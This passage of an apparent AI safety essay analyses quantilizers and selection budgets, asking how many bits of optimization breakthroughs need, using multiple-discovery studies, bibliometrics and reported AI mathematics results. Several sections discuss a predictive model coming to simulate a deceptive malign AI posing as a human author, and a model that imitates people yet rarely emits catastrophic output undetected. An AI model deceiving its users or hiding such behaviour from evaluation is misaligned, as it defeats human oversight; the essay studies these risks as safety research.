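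None of these studies could have detected a 10-bit gain. In the six-model study, models with an expert persona answered about 68 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, and raising that to 100 percent would have been a gain of only about half a bit. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also recorded each model's single most likely answer, so they did not measure how often a rare correct answer appears. A better test would sample thousands of answers to each of several problems that a model solves about once in a thousand tries, with and without the request for an expert. Until such a test finds a large gain, the 10 bits in the desalination example are only a possibility.

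### When the likeliest author is an AI

Jermyn's argument that more power means less safety applies to requests as well as to selection. A user who asks for an extremely capable person gets work near the top of the human range. If the user also draws many samples and keeps the best, the model may simulate a biologist more capable than any now alive, or a living biologist having the best insight of her life. Both are further from the ordinary good people whose actions Jermyn is willing to trust. The model also becomes more likely to simulate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, another outcome Jermyn feared.

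*Conditioning Predictive Models* explains the last danger with a comparison from chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a model asked for a better page than people usually write must divide its probability between rare human authors and AIs, and the human share shrinks as the requested quality rises.

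To see how quickly this happens, suppose the model gives a probability of one in 10 million to a malign AI being behind any given page, and suppose that such an AI could meet whatever standard the user sets:

| How often people write a page this good | Bits | Chance that the AI wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 9% |
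| 1 in 10 million | 23.3 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 99% |

A user who tolerates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic author can request about 16.6 bits of selection. The selection budget gives the same answer when c is one in 10 million and ε is 1 percent, so the danger Jermyn describes is an ordinary case of the c/q bound. Its unusual feature is that the catastrophic author always meets the standard, so the theorem's worst case is the expected one.

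*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the general rule that if a request describes something less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligent AI, users should expect the model to predict that AI's output, because such an AI could make the description come true. The comparison depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which users may not know. The probability it assigns to a malign AI existing rises with the amount of AI-written text in its training data and with its uncertainty about what other laboratories have built. Even a human-level attempt to write what such an AI would write could be dangerous to trust.

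A small experiment in the paper suggests that models do attribute text to this kind of author. GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and, when the text went on to name the writer, attributed it to "an AI writer". When asked for the author at the start of the essay instead, it gave the name Sophia. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had trained this version of the model further, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

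### Which requests stay safe

The paper's main recommendation is to ask for the most useful work that people could do without advanced AI. It considers several ways to extend how far such requests can safely go:

- The user can describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for instance one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips. This lowers the chance that an AI appears later in the predicted world, but can't rule out one that already exists.
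- Developers can train only on older data, when the probability of a hidden superintelligence was lower. The model then has less to learn from.
- Users can split a problem into parts and make a separate modest request for each. If each request has an independent 1 percent chance of involving a deceptive AI, users should expect to meet one after about 100 requests.
- Users can ask for less. They could write a list of increasingly improbable requests, measure the quality of the results, and stop once the quality no longer improves.

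The last method makes sense because if a model can't do better than a good graduate student, asking it for a Nobel laureate's work doesn't improve the answer but makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write. The paper also discusses asking for work from a future year, when great advances would be less surprising, but dangerous AIs would be too.

Asking for work that no conceivable human society could do remains unsafe under all of these methods. The paper's hope is to get work that is below that limit but beyond an average person's ability, and it acknowledges that such work must be enough to change the risk from AI. This limit differs from the critics' limit. A cure that would take a thousand gifted researchers 20 years is extremely improbable as one person's page, but it is well within human ability. Whether a model can safely be asked for it depends on the probability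 the model assigns to the thousand researchers relative to an AI posing as them.

### Raising the standard gradually

A commenter on Jermyn's post proposed an alternative to directly asking for the work of exceptional authors. The user asks only for the work of a pretty good biologist, and the developer adds the model's outputs to its training data. As the outputs improve, the model's standard for pretty good work rises. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer.

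Jermyn granted in reply that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from a human-like author to an AI one. But Jermyn found this only slightly reassuring, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

Gradual improvement doesn't strengthen the guarantee either. If each round keeps the top 5 percent of the previous round's outputs, five rounds can make an output 3.2 million times as likely as it was at the start. That is 21.6 bits of optimization, the same as keeping the top 1 in 3.2 million in a single round. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that training on AI-generated text teaches the model that such text comes from AIs, which makes the dangerous kind of author more likely. Gradual improvement does let people examine the outputs between rounds, but this helps only if they can recognize what is wrong with them.

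### Whether imitation is itself dangerous

All of these proposals assume that a model can imitate capable people without becoming dangerous in other ways. Yudkowsky doubts this in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a dataset can't contain the thinking underneath for a model to copy. He argues that training on words alone therefore probably wouldn't produce a powerful system, unless the system were powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", and then it would no longer really be imitating human thought. One commenter summarized this as the claim that strong imitation requires dangerous cognition, which is slightly stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote.

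One reply is that understanding a person is different from sharing that person's aims. A novelist can write a murderer's lines without wanting to kill anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that training a model only to predict text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting a model's internals might deal with the remaining risk. On this view, a model could be very good at working out what a biologist would write and use that ability only to write it.

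Accurate prediction can't settle the dispute. Suppose a model writes as people do, except that one page in a thousand is a disaster no person would have written. Its loss in predicting human text would be only about 0.0014 bits per page higher, compared with a total of around 1,500 bits for even a well-predicted page. No ordinary measure of accuracy would reveal a difference that small. A developer could therefore train a model that imitates people almost perfectly but has a c of one in a thousand, even if the people it imitates have a c of one in a billion.

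## Whether scientific breakthroughs are built from unsurprising steps

Asking a model for a leading expert's page, or picking the best of a thousand pages, is an attempt to get finished work in one go. Researchers usually make breakthroughs by trying something, testing it, and building on what worked instead. One reply to the critics is that a breakthrough is a chain of ordinary steps, and that a quantilizer could find each step with very little selection. The improbability of the whole chain would then be a poor guide to how hard it is to reach.

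### Twenty steps with a 1 in 4 chance each

Suppose developing a cheap desalination process takes twenty steps, such as choosing a polymer or finding a pressure at which it doesn't clog. A researcher who has the earlier steps right has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the next one right on each try. The chance of getting all twenty right at once is (1/4)^20, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Someone who can test only the finished process would therefore need about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. Someone who can test each step before going on to the next would need about four tries per step, or 80 in all.

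The saving depends on how good the tests are. Suppose they always pass a right step but sometimes also pass a wrong one, that one wrong step ruins the process, and that the researcher starts again whenever the finished process fails:

| Wrong steps that pass the test | Finished chains with every step right | Expected tries for one working process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 85 |
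| 1 in 100 | 55% | 140 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 12,000 |

Even fairly poor tests keep the search far below a trillion attempts, as long as the final test is reliable.

Real steps are not equally hard, and the amount of selection a breakthrough needs depends mostly on its least likely step. If each step succeeds with probability p per try and the tests are perfect, the expected number of tries is the sum of 1/p over all the steps, whereas the probability of the whole chain is the product of the p values. A second process might have nineteen steps with a 1 in 2 chance each and one with a chance of 1 in 2^21, or about one in 2.1 million. This is also a 40-bit discovery, but it takes about 2.1 million tries, nearly all of them at the hard step.

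### Harm in a step and harm in the combination

Keeping only the steps that pass makes each right step four times as likely as it was under the base distribution γ. The 20-step chain therefore becomes 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, times as likely. The same multiplication gives linked decisions a limit of (1/q)^n. The search now takes little computation, but the finished chain is as improbable under γ as before.

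As with the nanosystem's twenty ideas, the limit on risk depends on whether harm comes from single steps or from their combination. Some single steps are harmful on their own, as when a researcher tries a solvent that explodes. If, at every stage of the project, the next step drawn from γ has at most a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk for the whole selected chain is at most 20 × 4 = 80 in a billion, or one in 12.5 million.

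The phrase "wherever the project has got to" matters because people may be careful in ordinary laboratories and careless, or merely ignorant, with a material nobody has handled before. After nineteen selected steps, the project is in a state that unselected researchers would reach about once in 2^38 (275 billion) attempts. If the next human step in that state were always catastrophic, this would add only one in 275 billion to the catastrophe probability of the whole chain under γ. No record of ordinary human behavior could reveal the danger, yet the selected chain would reach that state every time.

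Other harms come from combining steps. An additive and a disinfectant, each harmless alone, might together form a slow poison. If one unselected chain in a trillion ends like this, the theorem's limit on the probability that the selected chain does too is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Tests on individual steps wouldn't catch the poison, though a test of the finished water might. Yudkowsky's self-replicating machines would be dangerous in this way, because no single part of one copies itself.

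### Discoveries that several people made

When several people take a step independently, that suggests it was not very improbable. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases in 1961 and remarked that people had been rediscovering the phenomenon since at least the early 19th century. Examples include the incandescent lamp (Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan), the jet engine (Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle) and the integrated circuit (Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce).

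According to Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The first condition is the same as having the earlier steps right. The second makes a rough estimate of p possible. If two of 5,000 researchers on a problem make the same discovery, the best guess for p is one in 2,500 per researcher, or about 11 bits. As before, p would be far smaller per page.

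Counting multiple discoveries requires deciding when two discoveries are the same. Social scientists have debated this for decades, sometimes fiercely, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine wires, while Noyce printed the connections onto silicon. Their inventions count as the same if the class is "an integrated circuit", but not if it is "a chip that a factory can print". Broader classes give more multiple discoveries and higher estimates of p.

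In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews attempts to measure the overall rate and concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big, but less so for other ideas. This is encouraging, since transformative outcomes are big by definition. But important problems also attract more researchers, so the expected number of discoverers can be high even when each one's chance is tiny. A quantilizer could match that only by drawing as many samples as the field has researchers, and it would have to recognize the answer among them.

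### Ordinary thinking or luck

Psychologists disagree about what kind of thinking produces these steps. Robert Weisberg argues that creative people think much as everyone else does and mostly extend what they already know. One of his examples is the discovery of the double helix. James Watson and Francis Crick borrowed the method of building physical models from Linus Pauling, who had used it on proteins. Their first model had three strands and was wrong. They reached the right one by correcting errors that colleagues and new measurements exposed. If each correction was a natural response to what they had just learned, the chance of success at each step may have been fairly high.

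Dean Keith Simonton puts more weight on chance. In his theory, scientists combine ideas with little foresight and keep the few combinations that work, so the people with the most successes tend to have the most failures too. He finds that the share of a scientist's papers that become important is roughly constant, however many papers the scientist writes. He also thinks luck can explain why different people independently make the same discovery, because the numbers of discoveries made once, twice or three times are close to what independent chance would produce.

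A quantilizer that worked as Weisberg describes could select mildly and often. On Simonton's account, it would have to select hard, generating a great many ideas and discarding almost all of them wherever foresight fails. Simonton's constant share of successes also suggests that expert prompts would help little. If famous scientists are famous mainly because they made more attempts, a page by one of them is not much more likely to contain a breakthrough than a page by a lesser-known colleague.

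### How surprising the best papers are

Bibliometric studies can test these ideas on millions of papers, though only with crude measures of surprise. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They scored each pair of journals cited in the same paper by how much more or less often the pair occurred than in networks with randomly shuffled citations. A pair that occurred as often as chance would predict scored zero.

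Most science turned out to be very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median score above 99.5, and under 3 percent had a median below zero. Uzzi and colleagues then split papers by whether their median was in the upper half and whether their most unusual tenth of pairs reached below zero, and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the top 5 percent by citations over eight years:

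| Typical pairs of cited journals | Most unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very conventional | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
| Very conventional | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional, with a few odd combinations. This looks more like the chain with one hard step than the chain of twenty equal ones. But reference lists may hide some of the odd combinations, since authors choose how to present their work. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in finding them.

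*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) measures surprise with a model that predicts the next year's papers. The study used about 20 million biomedical articles, 541,448 physics articles and 6.5 million US patents. The model learns which keywords tend to appear together and which are popular, then assigns a probability to any new combination. It does the same for the journals that papers cite.

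Given one real combination of keywords from the following year and one random combination, the model identified the real one 98 percent of the time in biomedicine, 97 percent in physics and 95 percent for patents. Real combinations are easy to tell from random ones, so this accuracy doesn't show that research is nearly predictable. If there were 10,000 keywords, researchers could choose four of them in about 400 trillion ways. Even if only 2 percent of those looked at least as plausible as a typical real paper, 8 trillion would remain, and picking out one of them would take 43 bits. Many of the 8 trillion might make equally good papers, so finding any good paper would take fewer bits, but we can't tell from the study how many fewer.

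Shi and Evans found that nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and cited journals were hits, meaning they ranked in the top 10 percent by citations in their year. That is about five times the base rate. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had unusual combinations of keywords but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average, which Shi and Evans attribute to disciplines giving prizes for work within their own boundaries.

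Very few hits are breakthroughs. Shi and Evans tested about 10 million biomedical papers, so their top 10 percent contains about a million. Surprise raises the chance of a hit from 10 to nearly 50 percent, a gain of about 2.3 bits, and the best group in Uzzi and colleagues' data gains only about 0.9 bits over the average paper. Finding a discovery that appears in one paper in a million would take more than 17 bits beyond the 2.3 from surprise. Citations are also an imperfect measure. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that they vary by field, respond to social dynamics, and miss some of what makes work original or useful.

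Shi and Evans also found that surprising success was most common when scientists from one field published in a distant field, solving a problem familiar to the people there. The most extreme of these "expeditions" were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. This finding may help a quantilizer more, because an approach that would almost never occur to a virologist may be routine to a crystallographer. A base distribution that includes scientists from other fields might therefore make a very rare step ordinary.

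### Improbable for good and bad reasons

Language models measure improbability more directly. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five models to score the abstracts of over 2 million papers, all published after the models had finished training, so that no model could have memorized them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8, or 3 bits per word fragment, means that each fragment is, on average, as hard to guess as one of eight equally likely options.

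Ordinary research articles had an average perplexity of 9.15 under Llama-3-8B, while papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.25. The difference is about 0.4 bits per token, or roughly 100 bits over an abstract of 250 tokens. Word choice explains only part of the difference, since replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's score by less than half a standard deviation.

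But the 327 retracted research articles in the same data averaged 12.09, almost the same as *Nature*'s list. High-perplexity papers were also overrepresented in both the most and the least prestigious journals. The 100 bits therefore can't be the amount of selection a celebrated paper needs. Selecting for improbable text would pick out mistakes as well as breakthroughs. Some of the improbability comes from experimental results, which a model can't predict with certainty.

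Zhang and Evans's use of training dates suggests a better way to test whether a discovery was a chain of ordinary steps. Researchers could take a model trained only on text from before the discovery, give it the state of knowledge before each step, and count how often it proposes that step. This would measure p for every step, including the least likely.

### Counting only the successes

Case histories and lists of discoveries contain only things that worked. Suppose a thousand projects each take twenty sensible steps and one of them succeeds. A historian of the successful project may conclude that sensible steps produce breakthroughs, although the same method failed 999 times. The historian also knows the outcome, which makes each step look more obvious than it was.

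Lists of multiple discoveries have a similar bias. Suppose that, at the start of a decade, 100 possible discoveries have two expected discoverers each, and 10,000 others have only 0.01 each. If discoverers work independently, researchers will make about 86 of the easy discoveries, 59 of them more than once, and about 100 of the hard ones, nearly all of them only once. Almost a third of the decade's 186 discoveries will be multiples, which seems to support Ogburn and Thomas. But the list leaves out the roughly 9,900 hard discoveries that nobody made, and a pivotal act could easily be one of them.

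Publication also filters the bibliometric data. Shi and Evans could evaluate only papers that had passed peer review, and say they would like to test the model on those that had not. *Bias against novelty in science* (2017) describes novel research as having a high but more uncertain potential for major impact. In *The Right Job and the Job Right*, high novelty raises the odds of a big hit by about half, but a novel paper's citations are less risky once it is in print, and the risk lies in getting it published. If journals reject many bad surprising papers and few bad ordinary ones, the published record makes surprise look more rewarding than it is for someone drawing ideas that no journal has screened.

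### Deep steps and shallow ones

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the rarest steps in a later part of the exchange that began in 2021. Yudkowsky described science as having some very shallow steps, many medium ones and a few very deep ones, with nothing working until all the pieces are there. He doubted that anyone could invent nanotechnology through shallow steps alone. Asked what else it would take, he mentioned discarding the generalizations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask.

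His evidence from ordinary science is that large institutions produce many competent-looking papers that don't add up to real progress. He said these publication factories would be far more productive if scientific reasoning were as easy as Ngo seemed to think. This counts against the idea that enough ordinary work must eventually yield a breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about ordinary steps that are each followed by a good test, because papers can be published without anyone checking their claims.

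Ngo offered two models of discovery. In one, scientists choose and test hypotheses in a very goal-directed way. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching with little connection to real-world consequences. The second model would suit a quantilizer, because a system could supply the patterns without pursuing any goal. Yudkowsky replied that the first model is true, and that flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in nonrandom places, with intuitions trained by past successes and failures. Ngo thought the first model probably fits human scientists better, but was unsure whether this is only because evolution has not optimized people much for science.

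Ngo also suggested that the deep principles behind engines were not crucial to building early ones. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until people understood quantities of heat. The history favors Ngo. Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines from 1712, about half a century before Joseph Black measured latent heat and more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Yudkowsky's point fits the later, much more efficient engines better.

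Yudkowsky allowed that he could be wrong and could imagine a shallow but skillful scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", though he would find it very surprising. At 1 in 4 per step, such a scientist would finish the twenty-step chain in half a second, so tests would take nearly all the time. Yudkowsky stressed that real tests are expensive and accurate simulations impossibly so. Ngo predicted that shallow methods would succeed in mathematics, as they had in the board game Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics is shallower than science, and it is also the field in which tests are cheapest. AI systems have since solved research problems in mathematics, but this does not settle whether they can do the same in the laboratory.

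Yudkowsky thinks the ability to take deep steps also makes a system dangerous. He asked why a system powerful enough to invent new concepts in unfamiliar fields would fail to notice that the world contains humans. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, Soares identified a related crux: whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of acute risk. Yudkowsky's argument applies most clearly to a system that developers train until it can take deep steps. Human scientists have taken every deep step so far, and they knew that the world contains humans. A quantilizer sampling from a model of their thinking would have to find a rare step, but it would have no particular reason to become hostile in the process unless the model was wrong.

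### Splitting hard thinking among many people

Some researchers hope to avoid deep steps altogether with a method called factored cognition. Someone breaks a hard question into smaller ones, other people break those down further, and each person works for a few minutes on a piece small enough to understand without seeing the rest. A model could then imitate these short contributions, for which human examples are plentiful and easy to check. If it imitates them exactly, no single contribution is more likely than it was under γ, so the factor of four per step disappears. The combined result could still be harmful, and there is no record of how safe it would be because people have never assembled thousands of such pieces into one plan.

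This approach relies on splitting the work without losing anything essential. Deciding which smaller questions to ask is one of the steps that Yudkowsky calls deep, and a person with ten minutes and no view of the whole problem is unlikely to do it well. Scientists who move into distant fields do combine separate pieces of knowledge, but they spent years acquiring those pieces.

Small tests have had mixed results. In 2020 the research organization Ought reported an experiment with short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was plausible, without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the arguments for false claims, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of a few steps. In the twenty-step chain, a test that passes one wrong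 step in ten leaves only one finished chain in 190 correct, so this kind of disagreement would be a serious problem in a long argument.

A year later, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages, then repeatedly summarizing the summaries. People could rate each piece without having read the book. Readers who knew the book gave 5 percent of the best model's final summaries 6 out of 7, about the average for summaries written by people, and gave another 15 percent 5 out of 7. Splitting the task therefore worked, but usually with some loss of quality. Summarizing a book does not require an idea that is new to the world, so the experiment could not test whether many short contributions can replace a rare one.

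## What AI discoveries show about the amount of search needed

Since 2023, AI systems have produced a growing number of results that nobody had reached before, most of them in mathematics. For some of these, the developers or outside testers have disclosed how many attempts they made or how much they spent. These disclosures give a rough estimate of the success probability p for new results, which sampling on problems with known answers can't provide. Each estimate depends on who chose the problem, how the answer was checked, and whether the failures were also recorded.

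### A million programs, then a few thousand

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in December 2023, paired a language model that writes short programs with a second program that runs and scores them. Its developers chose problems whose solutions a computer can score. One was to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. FunSearch showed the model a few of the best programs so far, asked for a better one, and repeated this about a million times. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

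A million samples is about 20 bits of selection. Google DeepMind reports that FunSearch used millions of samples, while its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, needs only thousands, which is about 10 to 13 bits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. When tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

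FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly worked on different problems, so the saving of 7 to 10 bits is only approximate. AlphaEvolve used stronger language models, gave them more information about earlier attempts, and could spend hours scoring a single program. Training those models had already done part of the selection that FunSearch did by sampling.

The finished program can be far less likely under the base distribution than either sample count suggests, because both systems built each new program on earlier ones, as in the twenty-step chain. The 20-bit figure applies to keeping the best of a million independent draws. If a system instead splits a million samples into ten rounds of 100,000 and starts each round from the best result of the last, each round can supply 16.6 bits, and the whole search 166.

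### Sixty-eight open problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogs on a website. They became a popular target for AI, with uneven results. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found published solutions that Bloom's site did not yet list. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI systems later solved were obscure and yielded to simple modifications of well-known techniques. They also repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate.

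In an earlier project, a team ran a proof-writing system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system settled nine of them, a success rate of about one in 39.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a harder test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and seemed the most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each got one attempt per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean, without internet access, within 72 hours and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two, and the other four solved none.

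Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various setups. These solved three more conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1.0 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 0 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 0 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1.6 |
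| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1.6 |

The last column treats a whole attempt as one draw and ignores the search Astra did within it. By that measure, five results that mathematicians would have been proud of required less than two bits of optimization each.

At $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Most of that money went to failed attempts, including all 172 that Astra completed on 56 of the other 63 conjectures.

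Those failures are weak evidence of how hard the 56 are, because Astra made only two to five attempts at each. Three failures in a row show only that p is probably below 63 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from a newer OpenAI model. Astra had solved five of the 68 and completed only one attempt at each of seven others, so at least five of the 17 are conjectures that it had failed to solve at least twice.

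The scores are also too low as a measure of mathematical ability because the proofs must be written in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture, about equal distances between points in a plane, in an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

### Short proofs that people had missed

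Bloom's first impressions of the five solutions help show how surprising the methods were. In Problem 548, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that if the points in a network average more than k − 2 links each, the network contains every branching pattern (a "tree") with k points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases.

Astra's proof is a counting argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call surprisingly short and elegant. It counts the ways to put a network's n points in order and then pick a later point linked to the first. If the network has m links, there are exactly 2m × (n − 1)! ways, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to order n − 1 points. If some tree with k points is missing from the network, an inductive argument shows that there are at most (k − 2) × n! ways. Together these give 2m/n ≤ k − 2. Since 2m/n is the average number of links per point, a network with an average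 above k − 2 must contain every tree with k points.

The proofs for problem 126 are also short and elementary, and Astra found three that appear distinct. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects that mathematicians will need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

Short proofs that people overlooked for decades complicate both sides of the argument about quantilizers. They show that some important results don't need a long chain of deep ideas, but also that people can be very unlikely to find a result even when it is short and elementary.

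### Selection hidden in the model

Suppose mathematicians have made 1,000 serious attempts at problem 548 since 1962, all without success. By the 3/n rule, p is then probably below 3 in 1,000 for one attempt by a mathematician, so a proof takes at least 8.4 bits of optimization under a base distribution of mathematicians. With Astra as the base distribution, it took about 1.6 bits. Astra's training and the search within its 20-hour attempt therefore supplied at least 6.8 bits. The true number could be 7 or 70, because 1,000 failures give only a lower limit. Part of the difference comes from Astra having read six decades of partial results, which the earliest mathematicians to try the problem did not have.

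A count of tries omits the many small rounds of selection that reinforcement learning built into the model before testing began. Nobody can recover the amount of that selection from the finished model. A tester could in principle measure it by sampling from a model trained only on human writing, but if that model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the proof, this would take trillions of attempts, each many hours long.

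If designers will tolerate a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, using 1.6 bits of selection requires the catastrophe probability c to be below about 1 in 300 per attempt. Reaching the same proof with 40 bits from a model of ordinary mathematicians would require c to be below about 1 in 110 trillion. The guarantee needed for Astra is far weaker, but the harmless record of human mathematicians is little help in estimating c for a model trained this heavily. The discoveries weaken the claim that new results are improbable under every base distribution, but they leave open whether the same results are probable under one that people have reason to trust.

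Writing proofs may be a task where c is small anyway. Epoch AI ran its agents in isolated containers, and their only output was a file for a proof checker. Yudkowsky had already conceded, in his conversation with Ngo, that an AI might search for mathematical proofs safely.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's releases in 2026 suggest that modest search is enough for many mathematical results. On August 1, it published solutions or major advances on ten long-open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten results would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

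On October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

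If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about one in 11, which is 3.4 bits. This is an average over problems of very different difficulty. Perhaps every problem had a 9 percent chance, or perhaps the model would solve 372 of them almost every time and the rest almost never. The release doesn't distinguish these possibilities, since it doesn't report repeated attempts. Epoch AI's results favor a mixture closer to the second, because Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the conjectures it solved at least once. (That figure is biased upward, since it leaves out conjectures that Astra might have solved with more tries.)

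The hardest problems needed more search. Weeks before the October results, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts the single agents that produced the October results with the large swarm that worked on Navier–Stokes, reportedly for millions of dollars. If a typical October result cost $500 and Navier–Stokes cost $5 million, the ratio would be 10,000, or about 13 extra bits of search.

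### What mathematicians have made of them

The number of correct results is still uncertain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs.

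Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published at the end of November, reports what several mathematicians thought of the 700 AI mathematical works that OpenAI released. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

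A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. It has kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides whether they are convinced.

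Checking can easily take more work than any other part of the search. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, used thirty referees to review 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. If a referee needs two working days per report, reviewing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts the same way would take about 3,600 working days, or 16 years of one person's time. The model took about three hours per result. A quantilizer that depended on such referees could apply only a few bits of selection, however easy it was to generate samples.

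### Who chose the question

An open problem that a model solves may be one it was always likely to solve. If a developer poses 4,000 problems and publishes the successes, the published list will almost certainly contain something impressive, even though the model has only about a 9 percent chance of solving any particular problem. People who need a specific result, such as a cure for one disease, face the smaller probability.

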